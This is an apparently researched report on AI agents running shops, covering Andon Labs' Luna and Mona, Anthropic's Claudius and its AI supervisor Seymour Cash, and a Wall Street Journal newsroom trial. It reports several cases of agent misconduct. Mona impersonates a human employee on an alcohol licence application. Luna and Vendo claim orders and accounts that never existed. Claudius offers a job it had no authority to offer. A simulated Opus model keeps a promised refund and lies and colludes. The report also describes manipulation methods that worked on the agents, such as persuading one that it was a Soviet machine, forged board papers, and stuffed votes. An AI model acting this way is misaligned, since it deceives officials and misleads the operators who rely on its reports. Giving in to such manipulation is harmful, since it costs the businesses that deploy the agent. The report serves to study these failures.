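Mona, another Andon Labs agent, runs a café in Stockholm. It went further than Luna by impersonating an Andon Labs employee when it applied for an alcohol licence. According to Observer, Mona expected officials to give a human priority over an AI. Observer does not name the model Mona runs on.

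Mona's application is the closest any later agent in Andon Labs' shops came to claiming to be human. But the application had an obvious purpose, and Mona apparently did not lose track of the fact that it was an AI. An operator who watched only for confused agents could miss this kind of impersonation, which may do more harm than confusion because officials have no reason to doubt a plausible application.

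#### False claims about its own acts

Luna also told callers that it had ordered tea from a particular supplier, although the shop did not sell tea. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) attributes this example to Andon Labs, which found that Luna sometimes made confident but inaccurate claims. As with Claudius's phone call in phase one, the agent reported an ordinary business act that it never performed.

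Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* summarises the second example, from a New York Times report. An employee who had forgotten her credit card asked Luna for a small advance on her wages. Luna offered to send the money through Venmo, but it had no Venmo account. Claudius, running on an older Claude model, had invented a Venmo account of its own more than a year earlier.

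Neither article says which model Luna was using at the time, and two examples are too few to estimate how often such errors occur. The examples do show that a Claude-based agent with far more resources than Claudius could still misstate what it had done or could do. A mandatory price check, like the one Anthropic introduced in phase two, would not have prevented either claim. The agent would have needed to check its order history or list of accounts before answering.

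Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, responds to a commenter who wanted logs separating the agent's decisions from those of humans. Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and consulted "the Board" when it ran into difficulties. That may well be accurate, but the post is weak evidence for it because Luna has told callers about an order it never placed.

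#### Staffing mistakes and a forgotten policy

Many of Luna's other mistakes involved no invention. Less than two weeks after the opening, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported problems with employees' schedules and large, unnecessary orders. Luna dropped its plan to staff the shop during a busy weekend period and changed its mind only after talking to the team, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. One hiring attempt reached a candidate in Afghanistan, according to Resident.

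Luna later approved every request for time off, including some at short notice that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. By August the shop had three employees and had lost $62,000, Entrepreneur reports. One of the employees, Kaia Rivera, said she had to manage her own manager because "she forgets things".

In the best-documented example of forgetting, Luna wrote an attendance policy after the shop opened and then lost track of it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan writes that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training over several months, but took no action under the employee's contract. Andon Labs eventually told the agent to search its memory for its own rules and to consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out.

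This was a coherence lapse because Luna lost track of an earlier decision, but Luna didn't invent anything. The policy was still in its memory, and Luna could find it once someone told it to look. Claudius's notes in phase one had the same limitation.

Entrepreneur states that Luna answered all 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries", which is inconsistent with the warnings that Stan describes. The two articles may cover different periods or employees, but both support Petersson's view that a human manager would have acted much sooner.

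#### Which model was running the shop

Andon Labs planned from the start to replace Luna's model as better ones came out, and has done so several times. Observer reported that the newly opened shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stan still named that model in August, but Andon Labs wrote in a post of 14 August 2026, reproduced by the Indian newspaper Sakshi, that Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 when it decided on the dismissal. Andon Labs' own account is more likely to be right.

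By July, Luna was running on Claude Fable 5. That month, an employee warned that they would be half an hour late, then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded this as "no issue", News Anyway reports. Evidently, Luna was still not strict about attendance, even after the change of model and the dismissal.

A later visitor found a different model running the shop. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, a podcast episode from 2 December 2026, includes a photograph of an iPad on the shop's counter. The screen shows Luna's name and gives its model as "Claude Fable 5.2".

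Andon Labs also replayed the dismissal with seven leading AI models and found that most of them would have made the same decision. The replay is a better controlled comparison of models than the shop's history, because the shop's staff and circumstances kept changing. But it tested what a model decides after somebody has raised the problem, and Luna's weakness was that it had not raised the problem on its own.

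## Did an AI supervisor keep the shopkeeper on track?

Luna looked up its own attendance policy only after someone at Andon Labs told it to. In phase two of Project Vend, Anthropic had given this kind of oversight to another AI agent, Seymour Cash, which was meant to hold Claudius to its targets. Seymour Cash mostly failed. Discounts fell sharply, but refunds and store credits rose, and the two agents sometimes messaged each other through the night about "eternal transcendence".

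### What the supervisor was for

Anthropic wanted to put more pressure on Claudius to perform and to stop it from giving discounts and free items so readily. Seymour had a tool for setting "objectives and key results", a common business method that attaches a measurable result to each goal. For example, Seymour could tell Claudius to sell 100 items in a week or make no sales at a loss. The two also discussed strategy in the agents' Slack channel.

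In the message that set the third-quarter revenue target, Seymour, the CEO, also told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Seymour's approval and that no price could have a margin below 50%. If the margin is the share of the price left after the purchase cost, a drink bought for $1 had to sell for at least $2.

In the same message, Seymour praised Claudius for taking $408.75 that day, about twice its target, and told it to "build the empire". Seymour reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a goal of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, but the correct figure is $12,350.80. The error is small, but Seymour was also a language model, so its figures needed checking as much as Claudius's did.

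The shop didn't always follow the margin rule. According to The Decoder, shop-branded hats sold at a loss of about 50% each. Anthropic isn't sure why they were so cheap.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

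Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which is stronger evidence against Seymour than the high approval rate. An employee who knows the rules may bring only reasonable requests to the boss, so a high approval rate isn't necessarily bad.

A full refund costs the shop more than a discount because it gives up the whole price. Suppose the shop buys an item for $6 and sells it for $10. A $2 discount still leaves a $2 profit, but if the shop refunds the $10 and the customer keeps the item, the shop loses the $6 it paid. Compared with a full-price sale, the refund costs as much as five $2 discounts. A $10 store credit also costs the shop $10 in revenue if the customer spends it on something they would otherwise have paid for.

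The table applies the changes Anthropic reported to an invented week.

| Concession | Reported change | Revenue lost before | Revenue lost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% | $100 | $20 |
| Free items | Down by half | $60 | $30 |
| Refunds | Tripled | $50 | $150 |
| Store credits | Doubled | $50 | $100 |
| Total | | $260 | $300 |

Outsiders cannot tell whether the shop gave away more or less money under Seymour, because Anthropic has not published how much revenue the shop originally lost to discounts (D), giveaways (G), refunds (R) and credits (C). If the average size of each concession stayed the same, total losses fell only if 0.8D + 0.5G > 2R + C.

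Seymour may not have caused all of these changes either. Anthropic also gave Claudius firmer instructions about discounts, and employees had started to get tired of pressing it for deals. Refunds may have increased partly because the shop was selling more, and some customers were probably owed refunds because their orders had gone wrong.

Anthropic suspects that the business started to make money in spite of Seymour, the AI supervisor that acted as its CEO. Anthropic found that price checks and better research tools helped much more. The timing also suggests that Seymour contributed little, since it was apparently in place by the third quarter of 2025, but steady weekly profits began only in October.

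### A night of celebration

Anthropic's staff sometimes woke up to find that Seymour and Claudius had been chatting all night. In the exchange Anthropic published, Seymour wrote "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE". It claimed that in 12 hours and 47 minutes the business had gone from $0 to $527 and gained an infinite sales pipeline across four continents.

Claudius called this perfect. It copied out Seymour's slogans with a tick beside each one, then repeated the figures as "ultimate completion metrics". It also mentioned 27 notes that recorded the "ultimate journey".

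The $527 may have been real revenue, as it is not far above the day's takings that Seymour had praised earlier. But Claudius's reply did not mention a customer, an order or a decision. If the notes existed, they could have caused trouble when Claudius later read them. If the agents wrote them all that night, they wrote one about every 28 minutes.

### The payment crisis

Agents could also become increasingly alarmed. In its August 2025 safety report, Andon Labs describes a "nuclear payment crisis" involving a supervisor that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Andon Labs does not name the site, so it is unclear whether the supervisor was Seymour. Customers were asking for refunds, which Andon Labs' staff handled manually, but the staff did not respond for some time.

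The supervisor's reasoning from 7:09 that evening includes two plausible claims, that task 442 was blocked and that nobody had replied for more than 30 minutes. In the rest, the supervisor described a catastrophe, writing that its "nuclear authority" was permanently blocked, that customer operations had been destroyed and that the foundation of its empire was gone.

Andon Labs found many similar passages from the same period. The agent had also created many practically meaningless notes and tasks in this style. Telling the customers that their refunds would be late would have been more useful.

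### How the language escalates

Andon Labs saw this tendency in many of the models it tested. It uses "escalation" to mean language that becomes more exaggerated as models respond to themselves and to each other.

A milder exchange shows how this can begin. After a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, an operations agent told its supervisor that it was researching a partnership. It promised a proposal within two hours and predicted more than $500 a month "with zero risk", although it had not finished the research. The supervisor made this optimistic guess look like a verified success by replying that excellent execution was "confirmed", repeating the $500 figure and calling it an "empire transformation".

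Each message then shapes the next, much as Claudius's own false claims may have shaped what it wrote later in the blazer episode. If one agent sends a triumphant message, the other is likely to answer in the same tone, which gives the first something even more dramatic to respond to. A customer's question or a failed order can change the subject during the day, but at night a channel reserved for agents may get no outside messages for hours.

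Two findings fit this explanation. Andon Labs found that agents were consistently wordier and less professional with each other than with customers, and Lu and colleagues found that the latest message largely determines how far a model is from its usual character.

However, a single agent can also escalate on its own. The published excerpt from the payment crisis is the supervisor's own reasoning, and an agent that keeps such reasoning in its context can react to alarmed text it wrote earlier.

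Andon Labs says that in extreme cases, agents perceive so much urgency that they stop using their tools efficiently. This could prolong the escalation, because tools are one of the main ways an agent can find out what is really happening. Andon Labs also warns that the language increases the risk of catastrophic misunderstandings, but it never saw an agent act on the talk of empire by trying to seize more power.

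Andon Labs found that agents got back on track when its staff or a well-meaning customer reminded them to make a profit and consider whether their plans were feasible. During the $1 Happy Hour, for example, a question about the offer's finances led the agent to ask Andon Labs for guidance, and it eventually cancelled orders. Seymour could have given Claudius such reminders at any hour, but it offered more praise in the overnight exchange.

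### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

Anthropic compares the overnight conversations with a pattern it had already found in Claude models, the "spiritual bliss attractor state". It described this pattern in May 2025 in the Claude 4 system card, the technical report released with the models. An attractor state is one that a system tends to move towards from many starting points.

Researchers connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them open-ended instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space to represent silence.

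Anthropic counted the words and emoji in 200 of these 30-turn conversations. "Consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation and "eternal" about 54 times. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual stage. Claudius and Seymour may not have had such an easy way to stop. They repeatedly used the word "final" in their messages, but Anthropic does not say whether either agent could end the conversation.

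In automated safety tests where Opus 4 had a specific task or role, it still entered this state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one test, it began by planning a criminal network on the dark web and ended with short phrases in the style of a Buddhist text. So having a shop to run would not necessarily have kept Claudius and Seymour talking about business.

The comparison with the shop is imperfect. Opus 4 is a different model from Sonnet 4, and its copies talked about consciousness, while the shop's agents celebrated sales. The payment crisis was not blissful at all. But in all three cases, a model kept intensifying a theme when nothing outside the conversation redirected it.

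### What changed in later models

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) covers the model that the shop adopted later in phase two. In simulated scenarios graded by Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 produced fewer unprompted prayers, mantras and spiritual proclamations about the cosmos than earlier models. It was also less emotive in general, which was partly unintentional.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a broader comparison in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model held 200 open-ended conversations with a copy of itself, again lasting 30 turns. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations but fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. How the conversations ended also differed between models.

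| Model | How many conversations ended | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular discussion of being unable to finish | 55% |

The ending listed for Opus 4.1 is Anthropic's later description of spiritual bliss, and it closely resembles the exchange between Seymour and Claudius. Such endings disappeared starting with the 4.5 generation.

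The newer models still got stuck, but in different ways. Anthropic observed that models lacked direction without an outside objective. Some invented a small shared task, but this structure faded within a few turns. An operator who searched the logs only for spiritual language could therefore miss two newer agents exchanging emoji or saying goodbye for hours.

### No blazer this time

The overnight exchange and the payment crisis were coherence lapses, because the agents lost track of how large their business was or how serious its problems were. Neither was an identity lapse, since no agent claimed in the published messages to be human or to have a body.

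Claudius had also lost track of its situation in the blazer episode, but customers saw those messages and objected. During the overnight exchange, the only reader was another agent, which approved of everything. No customer received a false promise, but nobody was there to notice the problem until morning.

After phase one, Anthropic worried that agents built on similar models could set off each other's failures. The overnight exchange is a mild example, since each agent encouraged the other's exaggeration.

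### Two agents with the same blind spots

Seymour shared many of Claudius's weaknesses, which Anthropic attributes to their common underlying model. A second check is most useful when the checker makes different mistakes. If each agent would accept half of all bad deals and their mistakes are independent, a quarter of the bad deals get past both. But half get through if the agents make exactly the same mistakes, which is as many as with no second check.

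An employee proposed locking in the price of onions in advance, under a type of contract that US law forbids. Claudius saw no problem, and Seymour called the arrangement "brilliant". Another employee had to tell them about the law.

A model may also favour work it believes is its own. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5* describes a test in which Claude models judged poems attributed to different models. All four Claude models were significantly more likely to choose the poems attributed to themselves, although Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias. Choosing between poems is very different from approving a refund, so this is weak evidence about Seymour.

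A supervisor built on a different model might have caught some of Claudius's mistakes, but it could easily have been too lenient as well. Andon Labs found that all its agents were very sycophantic, whichever model they ran on. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training models to be helpful, and other developers train for helpfulness too.

### The effect of firmer instructions

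Anthropic eventually solved some of Seymour's problems, including the all-night conversations, with "more aggressive prompting". It does not quote the new instructions or say when it introduced them.

It is not certain why the conversations stopped, because the shop also moved from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 during phase two. The newer generation did not show the bliss ending even in open-ended tests. Either the new instructions or the new model might have been enough to stop the conversations. Anthropic would have needed to run Sonnet 4 with the new instructions and Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones to separate the two effects, and it reports no such test.

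Tone can still cause trouble between newer agents. In coding work, Anthropic's staff saw Claude Mythos Preview give curt or "shouty" orders to subagents, the helper agents it assigns parts of a task to. While debugging a faulty system of several agents, it told the agents that one of them had "died" and that others might too. When asked to reflect on such messages, it recognised that the emotional tone was wrong and that its warning had probably triggered a problem.

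### A stable chain of command

In its unnamed deployment with a CEO, Andon Labs never saw an operations agent try to overrule or sidestep the CEO's decisions. It also saw no agent in any of its shops refuse maintenance or a shutdown.

The agents' obedience is less reassuring if their supervisor approves almost every request, because they then have little reason to disobey. But Seymour refused more than 100 requests, and Anthropic describes no case in which Claudius defied Seymour.

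People had more success in disrupting the chain of command. During a vote on the supervisor's name, an employee's unsupported claims led Claudius to announce that a staff member was the new CEO. Wall Street Journal reporters later used a fake board of directors against the supervisor.

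## Which mistakes with customers stopped, and which stayed?

Claudius became much better at ordinary selling between the two phases. By the end of 2025 it could usually find a product, price it above cost and complete the sale, and the shop rarely had a losing week. But customers could still fool it. In phase two they got Claudius to go along with an unlawful contract, offer an employee a job and announce the wrong CEO.

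### Bad deals in phase one

A customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online in the US. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. The sale would have made a profit of $85 before delivery costs. *AI Runs the Store*, from the newsletter AI Central, reports that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 during phase one, so this order could have made up about two-fifths of the loss. Anthropic charted the fall but gives no figures in its text.

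Petersson later told Latent Space that Andon Labs had wanted Claudius to act like an entrepreneur, who would not stock a product because one person asked for it but might if five others did. This makes Claudius's answer look less foolish, but putting off this request was still a mistake because the customer was offering more than six times the online price.

Claudius lost the most on metal cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and many similar orders followed. Claudius quoted prices without doing any research, so it sold potentially high-margin goods below cost. The shop's net value fell most steeply when it bought a large batch of cubes. Vedomosti blames the designers more than the agent, because the inventory system could not show what an item had cost. That excuses Claudius for losing track of costs, but not for quoting prices without looking up costs first, since it had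 a search tool.

Claudius also rarely adjusted its prices to demand. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, when it increased Sumo Citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, and kept charging $3 after a customer pointed this out.

Claudius handled some requests well. It refused orders for sensitive items and would not explain how to make harmful substances. When an employee suggested taking pre-orders for unusual products, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service for them.

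### A policy that lasted a few days

Customers talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes, and other people used the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away some items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although one of them pointed out that they made up "99%" of its customers. With that mix of customers, the discount lowered the average price by 24.75%, nearly the same as a 25% cut for everyone.

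Claudius told the employee this was an excellent point. After further discussion, it promised simpler prices and an end to discount codes, but it broke that promise within days.

Claudius priced the Coke Zero badly, but it stuck to that decision. Bringing back the discounts was a coherence lapse because Claudius had made the better decision to end them, announced it to customers, and then offered them again. A good reason, such as falling sales, could have justified the reversal, but Anthropic reports none.

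The policy announcement may have dropped out of Claudius's context window, and Claudius may not have checked its notes. Or the policy may still have been in context, and Claudius may have granted the next customer's request for a discount anyway. Better records would help with the first problem but do little for the second, which calls for firmer instructions or someone else's approval. Anthropic changed all three in phase two, so the later fall in discounts doesn't show which problem Claudius had.

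### What improved, and what the charts measure

In phase two, Anthropic found that Claudius could reliably source products, set prices that preserved a margin and complete sales, provided customers dealt with the shop in good faith. Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by the end, and the best-selling stress ball had a margin of more than 40%, according to The Decoder.

Anthropic's charts support the claim that the business improved. They cover the shop's financial performance over time, its profits across all locations, and the number sold and profit margin for each of the 15 most popular products. But the report's text doesn't give total revenue or profit, or specify whether the costs include Andon Labs' labour or the price of running the models. Because the profit chart combines the locations, it can't show whether the original shop would have made money without the new ones.

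A profitable week could still include many bad deals, because good margins on some products can cover losses on others. The charts are therefore consistent with Anthropic's joke in the same report that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most sought-after items.

The charts also leave out mistakes that people stopped in time. Anthropic writes that staff sometimes had to get the agents out of awkward situations with customers. If an employee cancels an absurd order before any money moves, the agent has made a serious error, but the shop's profit stays the same. Anthropic doesn't publish a count of these interventions, so outsiders can tell that the shop lost less money but not how often Claudius made a mistake.

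### Onions, a security guard and a stuffed ballot

The onion contract began when a product engineer asked Claudius about buying a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash looked up wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and proposed fixing the price of 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. The shop would pay the engineer the difference if they cost more than $0.65 a pound, and the engineer would pay the shop the difference if they cost less.

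At $0.80 a pound the shop would have owed $60, and at $0.50 it would have received $60. It would have sold no onions and charged no fee for taking the risk, so the deal made little business sense even apart from the law. Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the plan. The agents' error was an **unchecked claim**, since they researched the price but assumed that the contract was legal. A rule that made them check prices and delivery times would not have caught this.

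An employee reported seeing several people take items without paying. Claudius asked what they had taken so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way of identifying them. It then asked the employee to act as its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

Claudius **exceeded its authority** here, because nobody had authorised it to employ people. When another employee pointed this out, Claudius backed down and added that the CEO would have to approve the job anyway. So it could state the approval rule, but it had started negotiating without applying it. Luna later did something similar with its attendance policy.

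During the vote on a name for the AI supervisor, Claudius accepted unsupported claims about how many people had voted, and it confused naming the AI agent with choosing a person to run the business. One employee, Mihir, had suggested the name "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed a large block of votes for it and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir", after which Claudius announced that Mihir himself was the new CEO.

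Petersson remembers more ballot-stuffing in the same vote. One participant persuaded Claudius that he was speaking to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and that every Apple employee supported his suggestion, so Claudius credited the name with 164,000 votes. Petersson also recalls that the human CEO resigned the next day, while Anthropic writes that the project's overseers had to take back control. Both accounts could be true if the overseers arranged the resignation.

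In August 2025, The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Autonomous Organizations* described the 164,000 votes. The vote therefore happened before Sonnet 4.5 was released, so it cannot show whether that model would have made the same mistake. Anthropic does not date the onion or security cases, so they could involve either phase-two model.

Employees also tried to buy gold bars below their market value and persuaded Claudius to end every message with a particular emoji or sign-off. In another Andon Labs deployment, somebody copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and got the agent to agree to resell MacBooks for $5 each. Andon Labs attributes this to the tooling, which showed the agent only users' names. A better model might still have recognized that its operators were unlikely to want to sell laptops for $5.

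### Happy Hour

Andon Labs' August 2025 report contains an even worse deal, at least on paper. The agent behind the $1 Happy Hour, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, had agreed to sell one customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. At a customer's request, it was also adding ratings for "trust" and "business" to every message. The sale of credit then went as follows:

1. A customer, whom Andon Labs calls Mark, found nothing in stock that he wanted and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1.
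2. Another customer, Ben, asked for 1,000 of these credits for $1,000. The agent took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been a fair exchange.
3. Ben told the agent to do the maths correctly. It apologised for misunderstanding and offered him $50,000 of credit, which it called an incredible investment.
4. The agent let Ben pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. It also deducted $13 for his other orders and confirmed that he had $48,987 left.

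| Stage | Cash the shop receives | Credit it owes Ben | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben agrees to pay $1,000 for the credit | $1,000 | $50,000 | −$49,000 |
| Ben pays with the credit instead | $0 | $49,000 | −$49,000 |
| Ben uses $13 of credit on other orders | $0 | $48,987 | −$48,987, and the shop must supply the goods |

Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000. Paying with the credit did not change that figure, because the shop gave up $1,000 in cash but owed Ben $1,000 less. However, the shop no longer got the cash that was the agent's stated reason for making the deal. Even with the cash, the shop would have been borrowing at 4,900% interest, since it had to repay every dollar with $50 worth of goods.

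The agent rated both Ben's trust and his business at 10 out of 10 throughout. Andon Labs thought the agent seemed much more concerned with these scores than with profit. If so, it had lost track of its goal, so this was a coherence lapse as well as a bad deal.

In its later alert to Andon Labs, the agent listed Ben's $1,000 as a major injection of cash and reported a balance of about $1,001. Andon Labs does not say whether Ben had paid after all or the agent had forgotten that it had let him off paying. The agent also estimated that the Happy Hour goods would cost $493,345, against revenue of $40. It eventually cancelled orders, so most of these losses probably never occurred.

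Andon Labs also anonymised this example, so the agent may not have been Claudius. The company's staff regularly intervened in its shops, yet none of its agents had made a meaningful profit by then.

### Did training to be helpful make the agents lenient?

Anthropic suspects that helpfulness training caused many of these problems, and compares the agents' business decisions to those of a friend who wants to be nice. Petersson similarly told Latent Space that "deep down they are still helpful assistants", however firmly the operators instruct them.

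A pull towards pleasing customers would explain most of the pricing mistakes, which favoured customers. It would also explain why agents gave discounts even when their instructions explicitly forbade it, as Andon Labs found. That finding means unclear instructions cannot be the whole problem. The same pull would explain why Andon Labs' reminders about profit worked, since they would counter it.

Customers had an obvious reason to ask for lower prices and almost none to ask for higher ones, so an agent that believed whatever people told it would give away money even if it had no particular wish to please. The onion contract looks more like gullibility than a wish to please, since it didn't clearly favour the customer. Some of the losses on metal cubes happened simply because Claudius did not know what the cubes cost.

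Eagerness to please does not seem to explain several of the mistakes. An agent that was too eager to please should have rushed to order the Irn-Bru and listened to the customer who questioned the price of Coke Zero. Offering somebody an illegally low wage does not fit the explanation well either. Claudius also refused harmful requests, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because models learn to refuse such requests in training.

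Newer Claude models, if they were also trained to be helpful, are a more serious problem for the idea that such training always produces a lenient shopkeeper. In Andon Labs' simulated shop, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, after reasoning that every dollar mattered. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) relays a TechCrunch story that Claude Opus 5 also lied and colluded with competitors in the simulation.

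Petersson answers that the first shopkeeper came before developers heavily used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. On this view, helpfulness training makes leniency the default, but later training can override it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because both generous and ruthless agents would fit it.

A better test would give the same tools and instructions to two versions of one model that differed only in how much helpfulness training they had received. If both gave equally large discounts, that would be evidence against helpfulness training as the explanation. Anthropic suggested in its first report that developers might one day reward models for sound business decisions. It did not train a model to run the shop for phase two, so Project Vend never included such a test.

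### The office shop in 2026

In June 2026, Petersson told a conference for chief operating officers that six months after its installation, the machine in Anthropic's office "was doing so well that it started to become a bit boring". He added that he doubted humans could do much better. Lichtenberg (2026) reports these remarks in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* but gives no sales or profit figures.

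The shop opened in March 2025, so six months later was September. Only weeks earlier, Andon Labs had reported no meaningful profit from any of its agents, and the shop's steady profits didn't begin until October. Petersson may have been speaking loosely, and his description would fit the end of the year better.

Other sources agree that the shop now makes money, but they do not say how much. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) states that the shop eventually became profitable. An interviewer for Latent Space called it profitable in front of both founders, who did not object. Backlund said Claudius had become better at not quoting prices that were too low.

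Petersson runs Andon Labs, so he has an interest in the shop's success. He used the same appearance to recommend that large companies let an AI run a "shadow copy" of their business. On its Y Combinator recruitment page, *Andon Labs*, the company describes its goal as building organisations "without humans in the loop" and calls the Anthropic machine a huge hit. By September 2026 it was also opening its platform to others, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs has also published many of its agents' failures, so there is no reason to dismiss his claims. But without accounts, nobody outside the company can check his comparison with human shopkeepers.

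His claim also applies only to vending machines. Luna estimated that the much larger Andon Market cost about $14,300 a month to run and took in $6,000 to $8,000, a monthly loss of at least $6,300.

Before the conference, Andon Labs had about 25 Fortune journalists test another agent, Vendo, whose job was to buy supplies for the event. Vendo refused requests for firearms and marijuana. It also rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior Fortune staff to make a request look official. Claudius had accepted much weaker evidence during the naming vote, but it was a different agent, and Lichtenberg does not say which model Vendo used.

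Vendo had more trouble with the number of requests. It lost track of several orders and recorded purchases in its notes that it had not made. The night before the conference, it ordered everything in a rush, and the goods arrived just in time. Petersson acknowledged that the agent did well with a single task but struggled when people asked for a hundred things at once.

The office shop's agents also began making a new kind of mistake once they could buy from Amazon themselves. In spring 2026, Seymour told Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour would handle it. Claudius had already started to check out, did not read the message in time and cheerfully reported that it had placed the order. Seymour complained that this was the third time Claudius had failed to follow its orders. Claudius does not seem to have disobeyed on purpose, but the shop could easily have bought the item twice.

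### Lapses by phase

The table covers the office shop, including the later reports from 2026. "Gone" means only that nobody has reported another case there.

| Lapse | Phase one | Phase two and later | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be a person | One episode lasting about a day | No reported case | Gone |
| Sending customers to an invented payment account | Happened for a time | No reported case | Gone |
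| Selling below cost | Metal cubes, with a large loss | Few losing weeks, but branded hats sold at a loss | Reduced |
| Giving discounts and free items | Frequent, and resumed days after Claudius abolished discount codes | Far fewer, but more refunds and store credits | Reduced |
| Quoting without research | Low prices and hopeful delivery times | More realistic quotes after a required check | Reduced |
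| Accepting customers' unsupported claims | Talked into discounts | Stuffed ballots in the naming vote | Persisting |
| Overlooking the law | No reported case | Onion contract and a wage below the legal minimum | New |
| Exceeding its authority | No clear case | Offered an employee a security job | New |
| Confusing a name with an office | Not possible, as there was no supervisor | Declared an employee CEO | New |
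| Escalation between agents | Not possible with one agent | All-night messages, which later stopped | New, then gone |
| Conflicting purchases by two agents | Not possible with one agent | Claudius bought an item that Seymour had reserved for itself | New in 2026 |

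## What happened when a newsroom tested the old and the new setup?

After many months, Anthropic's staff began to lose interest in tricking Claudius. Anthropic wanted the testing to continue, so it gave a machine to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, an adversarial setting it did not control, where reporters tried the setups from both phases. Both versions ended up giving everything away, the old one after a reporter persuaded it that it was a Soviet vending machine and the new one after she showed it forged company papers.

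### The machine and its rules

*Incident 1313* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, dates the installation to mid-November 2025. The trial lasted about three weeks. According to the reporter's story in Globes, version one ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After a week, version two replaced it for the remaining two weeks or so, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour Cash as supervisor.

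Some retellings leave out this change. Wilkins's *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* describes both agents as working from the start. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* treats the whole trial as a test of the lessons learned in Anthropic's office. A reader of either would blame the newer setup for the old model's mistakes too.

The machine was a fridge inside a cabinet, with a touchscreen but no sensors, according to *Anthropic’s AI vending machine turns communist and gives everything for free*. Customers paid on trust, and a person restocked the fridge and logged the inventory. Claudius looked for products, set prices and took requests over Slack. It started with $1,000. At first a person had to approve its orders, but later it could place orders of up to $80 by itself.

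### Version one gives way

Claudius was strict when it had only a handful of users. It told one journalist, "I will not be ordering PlayStation 5s under any conditions". Then the newspaper opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists.

One of them, the investigative reporter Katherine Long, told Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, in the basement of a Moscow university. It took her more than 140 messages to persuade it. Claudius then announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", when everything in the machine would be free from noon to 2pm on a Monday.

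The giveaway soon became open-ended when another journalist convinced Claudius that charging for goods broke the newspaper's rules, and it cut all its prices to zero. TechEBlog, a technology blog, reports that Claudius called this "Snack Liberation Day". Other colleagues talked it into buying bottles of wine, a live betta fish and a PlayStation 5, which it justified as "marketing".

People may share some of the blame for the losses. A new PlayStation costs several hundred dollars, far above the $80 limit, so somebody probably approved the order or lifted the limit. None of the accounts explains this.

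The sources also disagree about the size of the loss. The reporter's story puts version one more than $1,000 in the red, while Wilkins reports about $1,000 of debt at the end of the whole trial. The newspaper's headline says "hundreds of dollars", and TechEBlog says thousands, which is the hardest figure to reconcile with the others. Nobody has published separate accounts for the two versions, so their financial results can't be compared.

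Claudius may have become easier to persuade as more people used the channel, but the change could also be due to the larger number of attempts. Suppose each persuasive message has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n messages works is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Five people sending ten messages each would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, and 70 people doing the same would have a chance above 99.9%. Long's 140 messages alone would have had a 76% chance. The real messages were not independent, since Long could learn from each refusal, but an agent that resists five users can still give in when 70 try, even if it has not become easier to persuade.

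### The Soviet machine and the blazer

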